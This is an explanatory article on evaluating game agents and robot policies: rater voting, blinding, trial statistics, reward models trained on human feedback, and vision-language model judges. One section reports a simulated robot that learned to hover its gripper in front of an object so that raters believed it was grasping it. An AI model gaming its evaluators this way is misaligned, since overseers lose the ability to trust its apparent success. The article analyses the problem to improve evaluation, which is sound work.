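Other recent evaluations avoid raters by choosing games and goals that software can check. *GameWorld* (2026) computes its scores from the state of the game and measures partial progress as well as success. The best general-purpose model it tested made 41.9% progress. A novice human player, also limited to 100 actions per task, made 64.1% progress and completed 55.3% of the tasks. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that GameWorld pauses the game while a model generates its next action, which removes the time pressure that SIMA 2 faced.

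Someone still has to decide whether a programmed check measures the right thing. For *Game2Player* (2026), people reviewed all 287 tasks to see whether the success conditions matched the stated goals. Reviewing a condition once takes much less work than having five people watch every attempt. But a mistake in the condition affects every attempt at that task, not just one vote as a careless rating would.

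A game's ending can also serve as the test. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents that killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, after more than 27 hours, while a fifth agent watched for cheating. No human has to judge whether the dragon is dead, but few instructions are so easy to check. The survey mentions BASALT, a benchmark that relies on people to compare attempts at tasks that are hard to define in code.

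### What five votes can do

Neither SIMA paper explains how the team combined the five verdicts or how often an individual rater was right. The simplest rule is to use the majority label. Suppose each rater is right 88% of the time, the middle of the range that the Playroom's agreement figures suggest, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The majority is right when five, four or three of the raters are right:

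0.88⁵ + 5 × 0.88⁴ × 0.12 + 10 × 0.88³ × 0.12² = 0.528 + 0.360 + 0.098 = 0.986

Five votes would therefore reduce wrong labels from 120 per 1,000 videos to about 14. Three votes would leave about 40, and seven would leave about 5.

Other ways of combining the same votes give very different scores.

| Rule | Player who always succeeds | Player who always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 98.6% | 1.4% |
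| Average of the five votes | 88% | 12% |
| Success only if all five agree | 53% | almost 0% |

This makes the 2024 scores harder to interpret. If the team averaged the votes, rating errors alone could explain the 11% for the agent without language. If it required all five judges to agree, 60% would be an excellent human score. The team said that disagreement among judges might make 100% unattainable, which fits averaging slightly better than majority voting but doesn't settle how it combined the votes.

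### When all five make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but raters who watch the same video often make the same mistake for the same reason. In the Goat Simulator 3 task "Lick a tire", for example, the camera follows behind the goat. If the goat's body hides its tongue, all five raters have to guess, and they may all guess that the tongue touched the tire because the goat was standing in the right place.

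An unclear instruction can have the same effect. The 2024 paper mentions "see if you can jump over this chasm" as something a user might ask. Suppose the agent jumps, falls in and dies. It has done what the user literally asked by finding out that it can't make the jump, but raters might all fail it for not reaching the other side.

In a hypothetical set of 100 videos, 90 are clear and 10 have a poor, misleading view. Raters are right 94% of the time on the clear videos and 34% of the time on the misleading ones, so their average accuracy is 88%. The majority vote is right 99.8% of the time on the clear videos but only 22% of the time on the misleading ones, where it is less accurate than a single rater. Overall, the majority is right in 92% of videos, compared with 98.6% if raters were 88% accurate on every video. Adding more raters would lower the majority's accuracy towards 90%, because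 a large enough group would get all the clear videos right and all the misleading ones wrong.

Publishing how the votes split would help to reveal this problem.

| Votes | All videos equally hard | 90 clear, 10 misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 53% | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 to 2 | 11% | 8% |
| Majority right | 98.6% | 92.0% |

The raters agree unanimously more often in the second column, but their majority labels are wrong nearly six times as often. Judging reliability by agreement alone would therefore favor the less accurate set.

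Rechecking close votes would help, but only 44% of the wrong labels in the second column come from three-to-two votes. For the rest, four or all five raters agreed, so the votes give no reason to doubt them. It would be more effective to test each task before the evaluation on a few attempts whose outcome the team already knows. If raters repeatedly get the goat's tongue wrong, the team can change the camera angle or drop the task.

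## Judging physical robots

The SIMA team could reload a saved game before each attempt, but someone testing a physical robot has to reset the scene by hand, and a cup picked up off the floor never goes back in quite the same place. No file records where the cup ends up after an attempt, so a person usually judges by eye whether the robot succeeded. Often the same person has also reset the scene and started and stopped the robot, and may know whether it was running the lab's new program or an old one.

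Roboticists call the trained program that controls a robot a policy, and they call each attempt at a task a trial. Trials are slow and expensive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduces a statistical test for comparing policies, says that evaluations usually use 10 to 60 trials. In the Standardised Test Suite, by contrast, each agent made 1,600 attempts.

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a test of how well GPT-6 Astra can control robots, uses the same success criteria in simulation and on real hardware. Code applies them in simulation, but a human observer judges the real trials by eye. When the robot had to wipe a whiteboard, the observer accepted a trial once the writing looked erased overall, even if faint marks remained. A stricter observer might have failed some of those trials.

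### An energy bar on a tray

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies on a two-armed robot that had to pick up an energy bar and put it on a wooden tray. A trial succeeded if the bar ended on the tray and the tray was on the table. Bumping into other items did not count as a failure. The rater had no part in training the policies and did not know which one was running. Each policy had 20 trials, two from each of ten starting layouts.

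Policy A succeeded 13 times and policy B 14 times, so their success counts barely differ, but they failed in different ways. In six of its seven failures, A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

A list of sub-goals shows this difference. Suppose the list has two items, holding the bar securely and leaving it on the tray. A achieves the first in 14 trials and the second in 13, for a total of 27 out of 40. B achieves them in 20 and 14 trials, for a total of 34. Engineers can also see from the sub-goals that A needs to get better at grasping and B at finding the tray.

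In a side-by-side comparison, the rater watches two policies attempt the task from the same starting layout and chooses the better one. Nobody did this for the energy bar, but readers can pair the trials using the published list of failures by layout.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 10 |
| Only A succeeds | 3 |
| Only B succeeds | 4 |
| Both fail | 3 |

A rater who cares most about success can choose on that basis in seven pairs, but needs another reason in the other 13. Suppose, as an invented detail, that B knocks over a cup in eight of the ten pairs in which both succeed, and that nothing else gets knocked over. The rater prefers A in those eight pairs. In the remaining five, she prefers B because it moves more smoothly, as the real policy B did in its successful trials.

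| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Two sub-goals | 27 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Three sub-goals, including "knocked nothing over" | 47 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Side-by-side preferences | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

B does better on the first two measures and A on the last two, even though the rater has made no mistakes. The success criterion doesn't cover the cup, and the list of sub-goals covers it only if the person who wrote the list thought of it.

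The ranking of real policies also depends on the measure used. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also tested three policies on flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. One had the lowest success rate of the three, 4 of 23 trials, but flipped the pancake every time. Another succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and flipped the pancake in 16 of them. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes an August 2026 leaderboard of 35 robot policies, on which VLAct ranked eighth by progress score and sixth by success rate.

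For a task like putting the energy bar on the tray, the success rate should determine the ranking. A robot that always grasps the bar but never finds the tray is no use to someone who wants the bar there. If the cup matters, the success criterion should include it so that every rater treats it the same way.

### Sub-goals and preferences in larger tests

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on only one, running 50 trials per task for each policy under each set of conditions. For the longer tasks, the person running the robot filled in a checklist of sub-goals during the trial without knowing which policy was in control.

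The list for setting a breakfast tray has twelve yes-or-no questions, including whether the robot opened the cabinet, put the banana on the tray and poured the cereal into the bowl. The progress score is the share answered yes. One question is whether the milk and juice cups are upright, so raters don't have to decide for themselves whether that matters, as they had to with the Playroom's potted plants. Placing the banana counts as much as pouring the cereal, though pouring is surely harder.

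*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) organised side-by-side comparisons of robot policies at seven universities. A central server picks two policies at random, and the rater sees only the addresses of the computers that run them. The rater arranges a scene, makes up an instruction, runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, and gives each a progress score from 0 to 100. She then says which she preferred and why.

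The researchers collected 612 comparisons. After each one, the rater also scored the other five policies on the same task, which made 4,284 trials in total. In 11% of the comparisons, the preference didn't match the progress scores, either because the scores were tied or because the other policy scored higher. In one pair, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but the rater preferred the one that did it on the first try to the one that dropped the mouse too early and had to pick it up again. In another pair, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, but the rater still preferred the one that put the cloth near a banana, so a preference doesn't show whether either policy performed well.

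To turn preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If raters prefer policy A to policy B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that they will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two directly. The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. This is false when every rater invents her own task, so Atreya and colleagues added estimates of how difficult the tasks were and how well each policy suited them.

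Rankings based on raters' preferences became fairly stable after about 100 comparisons and closely matched a ranking based on the progress scores from all 4,284 trials. But the same people gave both the preferences and the scores, so the match is weak evidence that they judged well.

### What the person at the robot can change

*RoboChallenge* (2025), a programme for testing policies on real robots, reports that a measured success rate can change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, even with the same props, task and policy. The programme had three groups of people run the same tests and traced some of the variation to how the testers placed the objects. It also describes a "sweet spot effect" among testers who adapt to the robot. A tester who has seen the robot succeed with the cup on the left may put it there again without meaning to.

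Matching the starting positions removes this difference between policies. At Toyota, the operator saw the live camera image laid over a picture of the intended scene and moved the objects until the two images lined up. This worked well for objects lying flat on the table but distorted tall ones. Operators also sometimes used the wrong object or left one out.

The starting layout can affect the success rate much more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each five times from each of five starting layouts, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts. If the weaker policy had been tested only from those three and the stronger one only from the other two, the weaker policy would have scored 100% and the stronger one 50%.

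Starting each policy from the same positions does not control for changes in the room. The weaker shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after the lab was reorganised it failed all eight trials from the same layouts. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a difference between the policies. Evaluators can address this problem by alternating the policies in random order. Toyota's operators ran every policy once from a given starting position, in random order, before moving to the next. A change in the light during the afternoon was therefore unlikely to favour one policy consistently.

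Blinding, which means not telling the operator which policy is running, guards against bias from the operator's hopes and expectations. This bias can affect how long a trial runs as well as the verdict. Toyota's operators ended a trial when the robot succeeded, became dangerous, or had made no progress for a while, so they had to decide how long to wait. They also let the robot do another task before the assigned one, which SIMA's judges would have had to count as a failure.

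The researchers later recalculated some of the scores as if each trial had ended at the time limit used in simulation.

| Task and policy | Operator decides when to stop | Fixed time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a mug upright, trained on many tasks and then this one | 88% | 50% |
| Turn a mug upright, trained on this task only | 84% | 46% |
| Move a kiwi to the centre of the table, trained on many tasks and then this one | 82% | 70% |
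| Move a kiwi to the centre of the table, trained on this task only | 44% | 20% |

Because the results depend so much on the stopping time, an operator could easily create a difference of several points by giving a favourite policy a little longer. Blinding makes that much less likely. It also matters at RoboArena, where researchers earn tests of their own policies by running comparisons, and so might judge their own work.

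*SiMDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, went further and gave the whole job to trained operators independent of the authors. The operators did not know which method they were testing, even while deciding when to give the robot its next instruction.

Like SIMA's judges, a blinded operator may still notice differences in movement. In the energy-bar test, policy B grasped lower and moved more smoothly than policy A, but the rater would not have learned from this which policy the researchers hoped would win.

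### Agreeing on success beforehand

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a case in which three of its authors watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. After pouring, the robot hesitated with the cup above the table, then put it down and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. Blinding them to which policy was running would not have helped, because they disagreed about the task and not about the policy.

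They recommend writing the criterion before the trials begin, which stops a rater from changing the standard after seeing a disappointing result. Their improved version requires the robot to put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. *REDIRECT* (2026), a study of how to correct robots' bad habits, uses a similarly exact criterion for placing a yellow cup inside a red one, requiring the yellow cup to stay there stably after the gripper lets go.

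Kress-Gazit and colleagues also suggest that the person who designs the task should write the criterion and somebody else should apply it, because a newcomer is more likely to notice what it leaves out. The three raters in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) instead wrote the scoring rules themselves, and a single rater scored all the trials of a given task without knowing which policy was running. This keeps the scoring consistent across policies, but if that rater misunderstands the task, there are no other scores to reveal the mistake.

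### How often a second rater disagrees

An operator who has to watch the robot, be ready to stop it and fill in a form will sometimes tick the wrong box. Toyota had separate people check about 27% of its nearly 2,700 trials, or roughly 730. These reviewers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of the trials they checked (about 17), and with 6.25% of the answers to individual questions about sub-goals.

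The sub-goals provided another check. The researchers corrected five trials in which the operator's overall verdict contradicted the answers to the questions.

The 2.31% is low compared with the Playroom, where agreement figures suggest that each rater is right 91% of the time. Two such raters would disagree on about 16% of episodes if they made mistakes independently. Toyota's written questions probably helped, and its tasks left less room for disputes over words such as "near". In *PROVE* (2026), which covers simulated robots that move around and handle objects, a second person gave the same verdict as the first in 95.4% of 1,000 trials.

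Agreement on finer scores is harder to interpret. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts each scored robot trials from 1 to 10 on completion, smoothness, collisions and efficiency. The reliability of a single expert's scores was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But the experts had been told whether the robot completed the task. Completion was part of the score, so some of their agreement probably came from that information.

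*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real robots, has three people score every recording of a real trial without knowing which policy it shows, and averages their scores. As in the Playroom, raters can replay a doubtful moment and correct for one another's mistakes, but they can't inspect anything the camera missed. One of Toyota's questions is whether the robot engaged the threads of a ring that holds a bicycle's brake disc in place. Someone standing beside the wheel can check this far more easily than someone watching a recording.

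*RoboDojo* also publishes its videos and scores, and allows appeals. Research groups have little reason to appeal a score that is too high, so appeals will mostly correct scores that are too low. The Playroom review was similarly one-sided because it covered only failures.

### Fourteen successes in 20 trials

Even if every verdict on the energy bar was correct, 14 successes in 20 trials leave a lot of doubt about how often policy B would succeed in the long run. A common way to express this doubt is the 95% Wilson interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to help train robots, gives the formula, where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96:

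[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 20, this becomes (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or 48% to 85%. Policy A's 13 successes give an interval of 43% to 82%, which overlaps almost completely with the first. If the true rates were 65% and 70%, researchers would need about 1,400 independent trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Comparing the trials with matched layouts leads to the same conclusion. Only seven pairs had different outcomes, and those split almost evenly, four to three.

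Policy B's interval is probably still too narrow for predicting its success from new layouts. B got the same result on both attempts from every layout, so the second attempts added almost no information. Counting each layout once gives 7 successes in 10, with an interval from 40% to 89%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials can also be correlated because they share an operator or a set-up.

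With so few trials, rater error matters much less than sampling error. The interval for 14 successes in 20 trials is 37 points wide. At Toyota's rate of disagreement, a second person would change fewer than one verdict in 20 on average, and one changed verdict moves the score by five points. Raters who judge only 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly would make a true success rate of 75% appear as 70%.

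More trials reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

With those 90% accurate raters, the true rate of 75% is well inside the interval for 20 trials but outside the interval for 1,000. A team with only 20 trials should therefore usually use any extra time to run more, preferably from new layouts, while a team with several hundred should start measuring how accurate its raters are.

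Reporting has improved, though unevenly. *REDIRECT* ran 20 physical trials for each version of a policy and published Wilson confidence intervals. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data more efficiently, compared policies from 50 shared starting positions and used statistical tests for matched pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, criticises RoboArena for publishing neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

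The survey also describes scoring progress on a continuous scale. In one case, this established a difference in 18 trials, where success-or-failure verdicts would have needed 80. Fewer trials help a lot when someone has to reset the table every time. But the method depends on raters giving consistent progress scores, which the Playroom team could not get them to do, and a policy that makes more progress does not always succeed more often. Policy B would get a high progress score for its secure grip on the energy bar even in the trials where the bar never reached the tray.

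## Models trained on raters' verdicts

Five raters can watch every video in an evaluation, but an agent makes too many attempts during training for them to watch them all. Researchers therefore train models to predict the raters' verdicts. An evaluation model estimates an agent's success rate without new ratings. A reward model scores the agent's attempts during training, so the agent learns to repeat whatever scores well.

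### From a recording to a predicted verdict

In 2020, the Playroom team trained an evaluation model on the labels from its human episodes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes the model, which takes in the words of the setter's instruction and 32 frames spaced evenly from the instruction to the end of the episode. One neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers. Another combines these numbers with the words and outputs a probability that the episode succeeded.

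Before training, these probabilities are no better than guesses. Training compares each one with the majority label and adjusts the networks to reduce the loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the raters marked a success and 0 if they marked a failure. For an episode that raters passed, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.61. After training on many episodes, the model gives high probabilities to the kinds of recording that raters tend to pass.

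People succeed so often in the Playroom that a model could achieve a low loss by predicting success almost every time. To prevent this, the team trained the model on equal numbers of successes and failures. The team also swapped instructions between successful episodes and trained the model to tell which instructions no longer matched the video. Someone who lifts a red plane has probably not put a white robot on the bed, so a swap creates a mismatch without a rater's help. With this extra training, the score the team used to choose between models improved by 3.38%.

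### Accurate averages from poor verdicts

The finished model had a balanced accuracy of 82.17% on human episodes but only 62.47% on the best agent's. Additional human ratings had an average balanced accuracy of 90.24% across episodes by people and several agents. The model's predicted success rates still closely tracked the raters' across agents, with an R² of 0.923, where 1 would mean that every agent lay exactly on the trend line. The trend line was also close to the line on which predicted and actual rates are equal.

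A success rate depends on how many episodes pass, but not on which ones. In an invented example, a model judges 100 episodes from each of two agents.

| | Better agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 57 | 20 |
| Real successes that the model passes | 39 | 8 |
| Failures that the model passes | 18 | 12 |
| Predicted success rate | 57% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 62.5% |

The model misclassifies 36 of the better agent's episodes and 24 of the weaker one's, but the errors for each agent cancel out, so both predicted rates are exactly right.

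The model's errors cancel out for both agents only because it passes 42% of the better agent's failures and 15% of the weaker one's. If a model with a balanced accuracy of 62.47% passed failures at one fixed rate and successes at another, regardless of the agent, it would predict gaps between agents only a quarter as large as the real ones. This model got the gaps roughly right, so its verdicts probably depended partly on how competent an agent looked in general. A capable agent's failures are often near misses, while a weak agent may just wander around.

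In an extreme case, a model could recognise each agent by its movements and pass a random 57% of one agent's episodes and a random 20% of another's. Its R² would be almost perfect, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The high R² is therefore good evidence that the 2020 model could rank agents like those in the test, which ranged from nearly random to fairly capable, but much weaker evidence that it could reward an agent for the right episodes.

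Accuracy probably dropped from people to agents because the training data came only from people. Human episodes usually ended soon after the success, while agents' episodes ran for a fixed time. A different design that also learned to predict the moment of success did better on some agents, but its overall validation score was slightly lower, at 75.84% against 76.08%.

Question answering was even harder for the model, which had to combine the solver's reply with the video and the question. The human episodes also contained few wrong answers to learn from. An early version ranked the agents almost correctly but judged too many episodes successful, and its balanced accuracy was significantly worse than for instructions. The gaps between video frames may also have reduced accuracy, because an object visible for only half a second, such as a third chair, can be missed between two frames.

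### How much one verdict can teach

An agent that starts with no skills fails almost every time, so nearly all its verdicts are the same. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives this as a reason to train agents by imitation before using human verdicts. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a verdict is. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

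A verdict cannot carry more information about the agent's behaviour than this.

| Success rate | Maximum information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 20% (the plain imitator in 2020) | 0.72 bits |
| 2.3% (the same agent without vision) | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits |

When an agent succeeds in 0.1% of episodes, about 88 verdicts together carry at most as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time. Raters who judged 1,000 episodes would see one success on average and have a 37% chance of seeing none. At one minute per episode, judging them all would take nearly 17 hours.

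If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 episodes and raters mistakenly pass 1% of its failures, they will pass about ten failures along with the one real success. An agent trained on those verdicts would be rewarded mostly for failing.

Raters can give more information about a weak agent by saying which of two failed attempts was better. The Playroom team expected early progress to be slow even with such comparisons, because an untrained agent's first attempts are hard to tell apart. Imitation avoids this stage by producing an agent that succeeds often enough for raters' judgements to vary between attempts.

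### Marks of progress and error

The team followed this plan in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In five-minute episodes, people gave instructions to an agent that had already learned by imitation. Raters then skipped through the recordings and clicked wherever the agent had made progress toward the goal or made a mistake.

The rating instructions used the example "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Solvers earned a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark for picking up another object, wandering into the wrong room or knocking things over. They now also got credit for conversation. If the setter mentioned a ball, a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?" earned a positive mark.

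Raters made 5.1 million marks in 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater, so a careless mark usually couldn't be outvoted. But marks are easier to give consistently than the progress curves that the team had abandoned in 2020. Two raters may disagree about whether holding the duck is 30% or 60% of the task, but both can see that it is better than not holding it. Raters also didn't have to compare different episodes, which might have different rooms and tasks.

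The reward model assigns a utility to the recording up to each moment. The Bradley-Terry model, which RoboArena used to rank robot policies, converts the difference in utility between two moments of an episode into the probability that the later one is better. Training raises this probability if raters made only positive marks between the two moments, and lowers it if they made only negative marks. The team left out pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

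In one real episode, the setter asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bath tub. Suppose the utility starts at 0, rises to 1 when the agent picks up the roll, falls to 0.2 when it drops the roll on the floor, and reaches 2.5 when the roll is in the tub. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, so the rewards are +1, −0.8 and +2.3. They total 2.5, the same as if the agent had never dropped the roll. An agent can't build up a large total by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, provided that the utility falls with each drop.

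During training, the agent practised with replayed setters in recreated rooms and kept imitating people at the same time. The team then compared it with an agent trained only by imitation, in three ways:

- Code scored both agents on the six scripted probe tasks. The agent trained on feedback did better on all of them and succeeded about twice as often at placing objects.
- Raters judged recordings of ten attempts at each of the 162 hard scenarios. They gave the agent trained on feedback a significantly higher success rate.
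- Setters judged the agents live. The agent trained on feedback succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another.

The paper describes no expert panel. The probes were the only separate test with clear-cut answers, and they are the best evidence that the agent improved. The reward model learned from people who watched recordings, so it may have learned their blind spots. The raters and setters who judged the final agents probably shared many of them. Code that measures the distance between a ball and a bed does not have these blind spots, though it may count the task as done when the agent never puts the ball down.

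The live result needs more caution. If the agent's 89% success rate is 92% or 93% of the human rate, people succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with 73% on the original Standardised Test Suite. Either the live instructions were easier or the setters were more lenient than raters, and either would make the agent look closer to people than it would on a harder test.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have already marked, so it can become outdated as the agent improves. For a tower-building task, the team collected marks on 55,000 episodes, trained a new agent, and then collected another 66,000 episodes with it. Each round raised the success rate, and the second agent scored higher than people on the team's tower scenarios.

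The marks may also discourage useful behaviour. Raters find it easier to judge what has just happened than its later consequences, and every mark counts equally. An agent that has to look for the duck might get a negative mark for each wrong room it enters, and learn to stop searching.

### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

Training on human judgements also rewards an agent for looking successful from where the raters are watching. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that non-experts could train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by comparing short clips. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes how a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and chooses the one that better shows progress towards the goal. These choices train a reward predictor, and the agent learns to increase the reward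 it predicts.

In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. In a flat image, a gripper that happens to stop in front of an object looks much like one that is holding it. Raters prefer a clip showing this to one in which the gripper is far away, so the predictor learns to reward it. The agent then repeats the movement, which is easier than a real grasp.

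OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This solved the problem for that task, but raters can misjudge other tasks for different reasons. More raters would not have helped if they all saw the same view, and a reward model that counted the hovering gripper as a success would have agreed with its raters. Discovering the mistake requires other evidence, such as a second camera or code that checks for contact.

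Training can also turn a rare rating error into a common one. Suppose raters always mistake a hovering gripper for a grasp but judge everything else correctly. If the agent hovers in 1% of its episodes, the raters are right 99% of the time. If the agent then learns to hover in 80% of its episodes, their accuracy falls to 20%, although they are judging exactly as before. Rater accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work afterwards.

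Even without such training, people miss small physical events on video. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety test for robot manipulation, compared its automatic evaluators with people who labelled 240 simulated episodes as safe or unsafe. The automatic evaluators flagged 98.77% of the episodes that people called unsafe, and people agreed with 95.81% of the flags. *SafeStage* treats the human labels as a consistency check rather than the truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see. Some of the disagreements may come from contacts that people missed.

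### Vision-language models as judges

The 2020 evaluation model learned to recognize success almost entirely from Playroom episodes. A vision-language model has already learned about objects and actions from large collections of images and text, so it might be able to judge a task without training on ratings of it.

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, trained a model called Flamingo on labels from 546,887 Playroom recordings. For each short clip, Flamingo answered a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" An episode passed if Flamingo answered yes for any of its clips. The raters' majority label was treated as correct, and individual raters matched it with a balanced accuracy of about 88%.

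On familiar tasks, Flamingo scored 83.4% for new recordings and 85.0% for recordings of new agents. An evaluation model designed for the Playroom scored 80.6% and 85.4%. On new tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the Playroom model to 49.9%, no better than chance. Flamingo was therefore nearly as accurate as a single rater on the kinds of request it had trained on, but not on new ones, where an automatic judge would save the most work.

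Newer general-purpose models can judge episodes without special training. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts, mostly by real robots, from 14 public sources, and treated each source's own labels as correct. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with human raters' verdicts on 100 clips from RoboArena, half of them successes.

| Judge | Task | Who or what supplied the truth | Balanced accuracy |
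|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Familiar Playroom tasks | Majority of raters | 83% to 85% |
| Flamingo | New Playroom tasks | Majority of raters | 59% |
| Flamingo | Inserting a gear | Human annotators | 94% to 96% |
| Flamingo | Removing a gear | Human annotators | 82% to 87% |
| Flamingo | Everyday actions filmed by the person doing them | Annotators who marked when an object changed | 62% |
| GPT-5 | Varied RoboArena tasks | RoboArena's raters | 78% |
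| Best in *FailBench* | Varied RoboArena tasks | RoboArena's raters | 73% |
| Best in *FailBench* | Robot tasks with deliberate mistakes | The source's labels | 95% |
| Best in *FailBench* | Assembly of small parts | The source's labels | 60% |

The gear results overstate accuracy because the test included all the training episodes as well as 2,076 new ones. When Du and colleagues switched to a camera that Flamingo had not trained on, the model was about 90% accurate at judging gear insertions and 76% to 79% accurate at judging removals. Classifiers built specifically for the gears fell from at least 97% with the original camera to between 51% and 86% with the new one.

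Gemini 3 Flash had the best average in *FailBench*, at 77%. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. That detail may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. A person watching the same wide shot could also miss the gap under the peg, so the 60% score on assembly tasks doesn't prove that models are worse judges than people with the same view. The models tested weren't the most capable of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

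Combining model judges helped less than combining five independent human votes would. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 78%, while the best single model in that comparison scored 76%. Navasardyan and colleagues left out two judges that called almost everything a failure, and still found 59 attempts that all the other 11 got wrong.

Some model judges are too lenient and others are too strict. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of their strongest models, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to count an attempt as a success when the evidence was unclear. GPT-5 was too strict in the *OSCAR* test, where it rejected 34% of the successes and passed only 10% of the failures. With those error rates, a robot that succeeds 75% of the time would appear to succeed only 52% of the time. *OSCAR* also used GPT-5 to judge videos generated by a model that predicts what a robot's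 camera would see, and the judge's accuracy on real clips may not carry over to them.

Special training can produce much higher scores on a narrow test. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes, all with the same model of robot arm. But in *FailBench*, all five judges specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. They may have learned details of one laboratory's robot and camera that did not apply elsewhere.

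Chen puts the computing cost at about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, not counting the cost of preparing the videos. At that price, a laboratory can afford to run the judge on all its episodes, and its raters' time is better spent labelling a sample of them to measure how often the judge is wrong.

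## Open-ended and ambiguous instructions

A setter in the Playroom asked for "the object next to the magenta table", presumably meaning a red aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which also fitted the description. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts this as a success.

The phrase "the object" suggests that there was only one, and the setter may have thought so. The solver could not be sure what the setter meant, and neither could a rater who saw only the solver's view.

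Marking a failure would also make the test worse. If two objects stand by the table and nothing indicates which one the setter means, a solver can only guess and will be wrong half the time, so the success rate would depend partly on luck.

The rater should therefore mark a success and note that another object also fitted the words. Only the setter can say whether they got the object they intended. On a form with separate boxes for the wording and the intention, the rater would write "yes" in the first and "probably not" in the second, and the "probably not" would be a criticism of the instruction rather than the solver.

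### Where success or failure stops working

In the keyboard episode, it is unclear which object the instruction refers to, but the setter can settle this by saying which one was meant. Other instructions raise problems that more information would not resolve.

Some instructions set a vague standard. Suppose a setter asks for "a simple arrangement" of toys and the solver puts three balls in a rough line. Raters can all see where the balls are, but they may disagree about whether a rough line is an arrangement. No single measurement can settle that question the way a distance limit can settle what counts as "near".

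Other instructions allow many acceptable results. One Playroom prompt was "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", and a setter could leave the choice to the solver by typing "bring me some toys". In the Playhouse, some setters had no prompt and could ask for anything. Almost anything satisfies an instruction to "perform an activity of your choice". Raters might agree perfectly on whether a solver had completed it, but the verdict would be useless because a solver who builds a tower and one who walks in circles would both pass.

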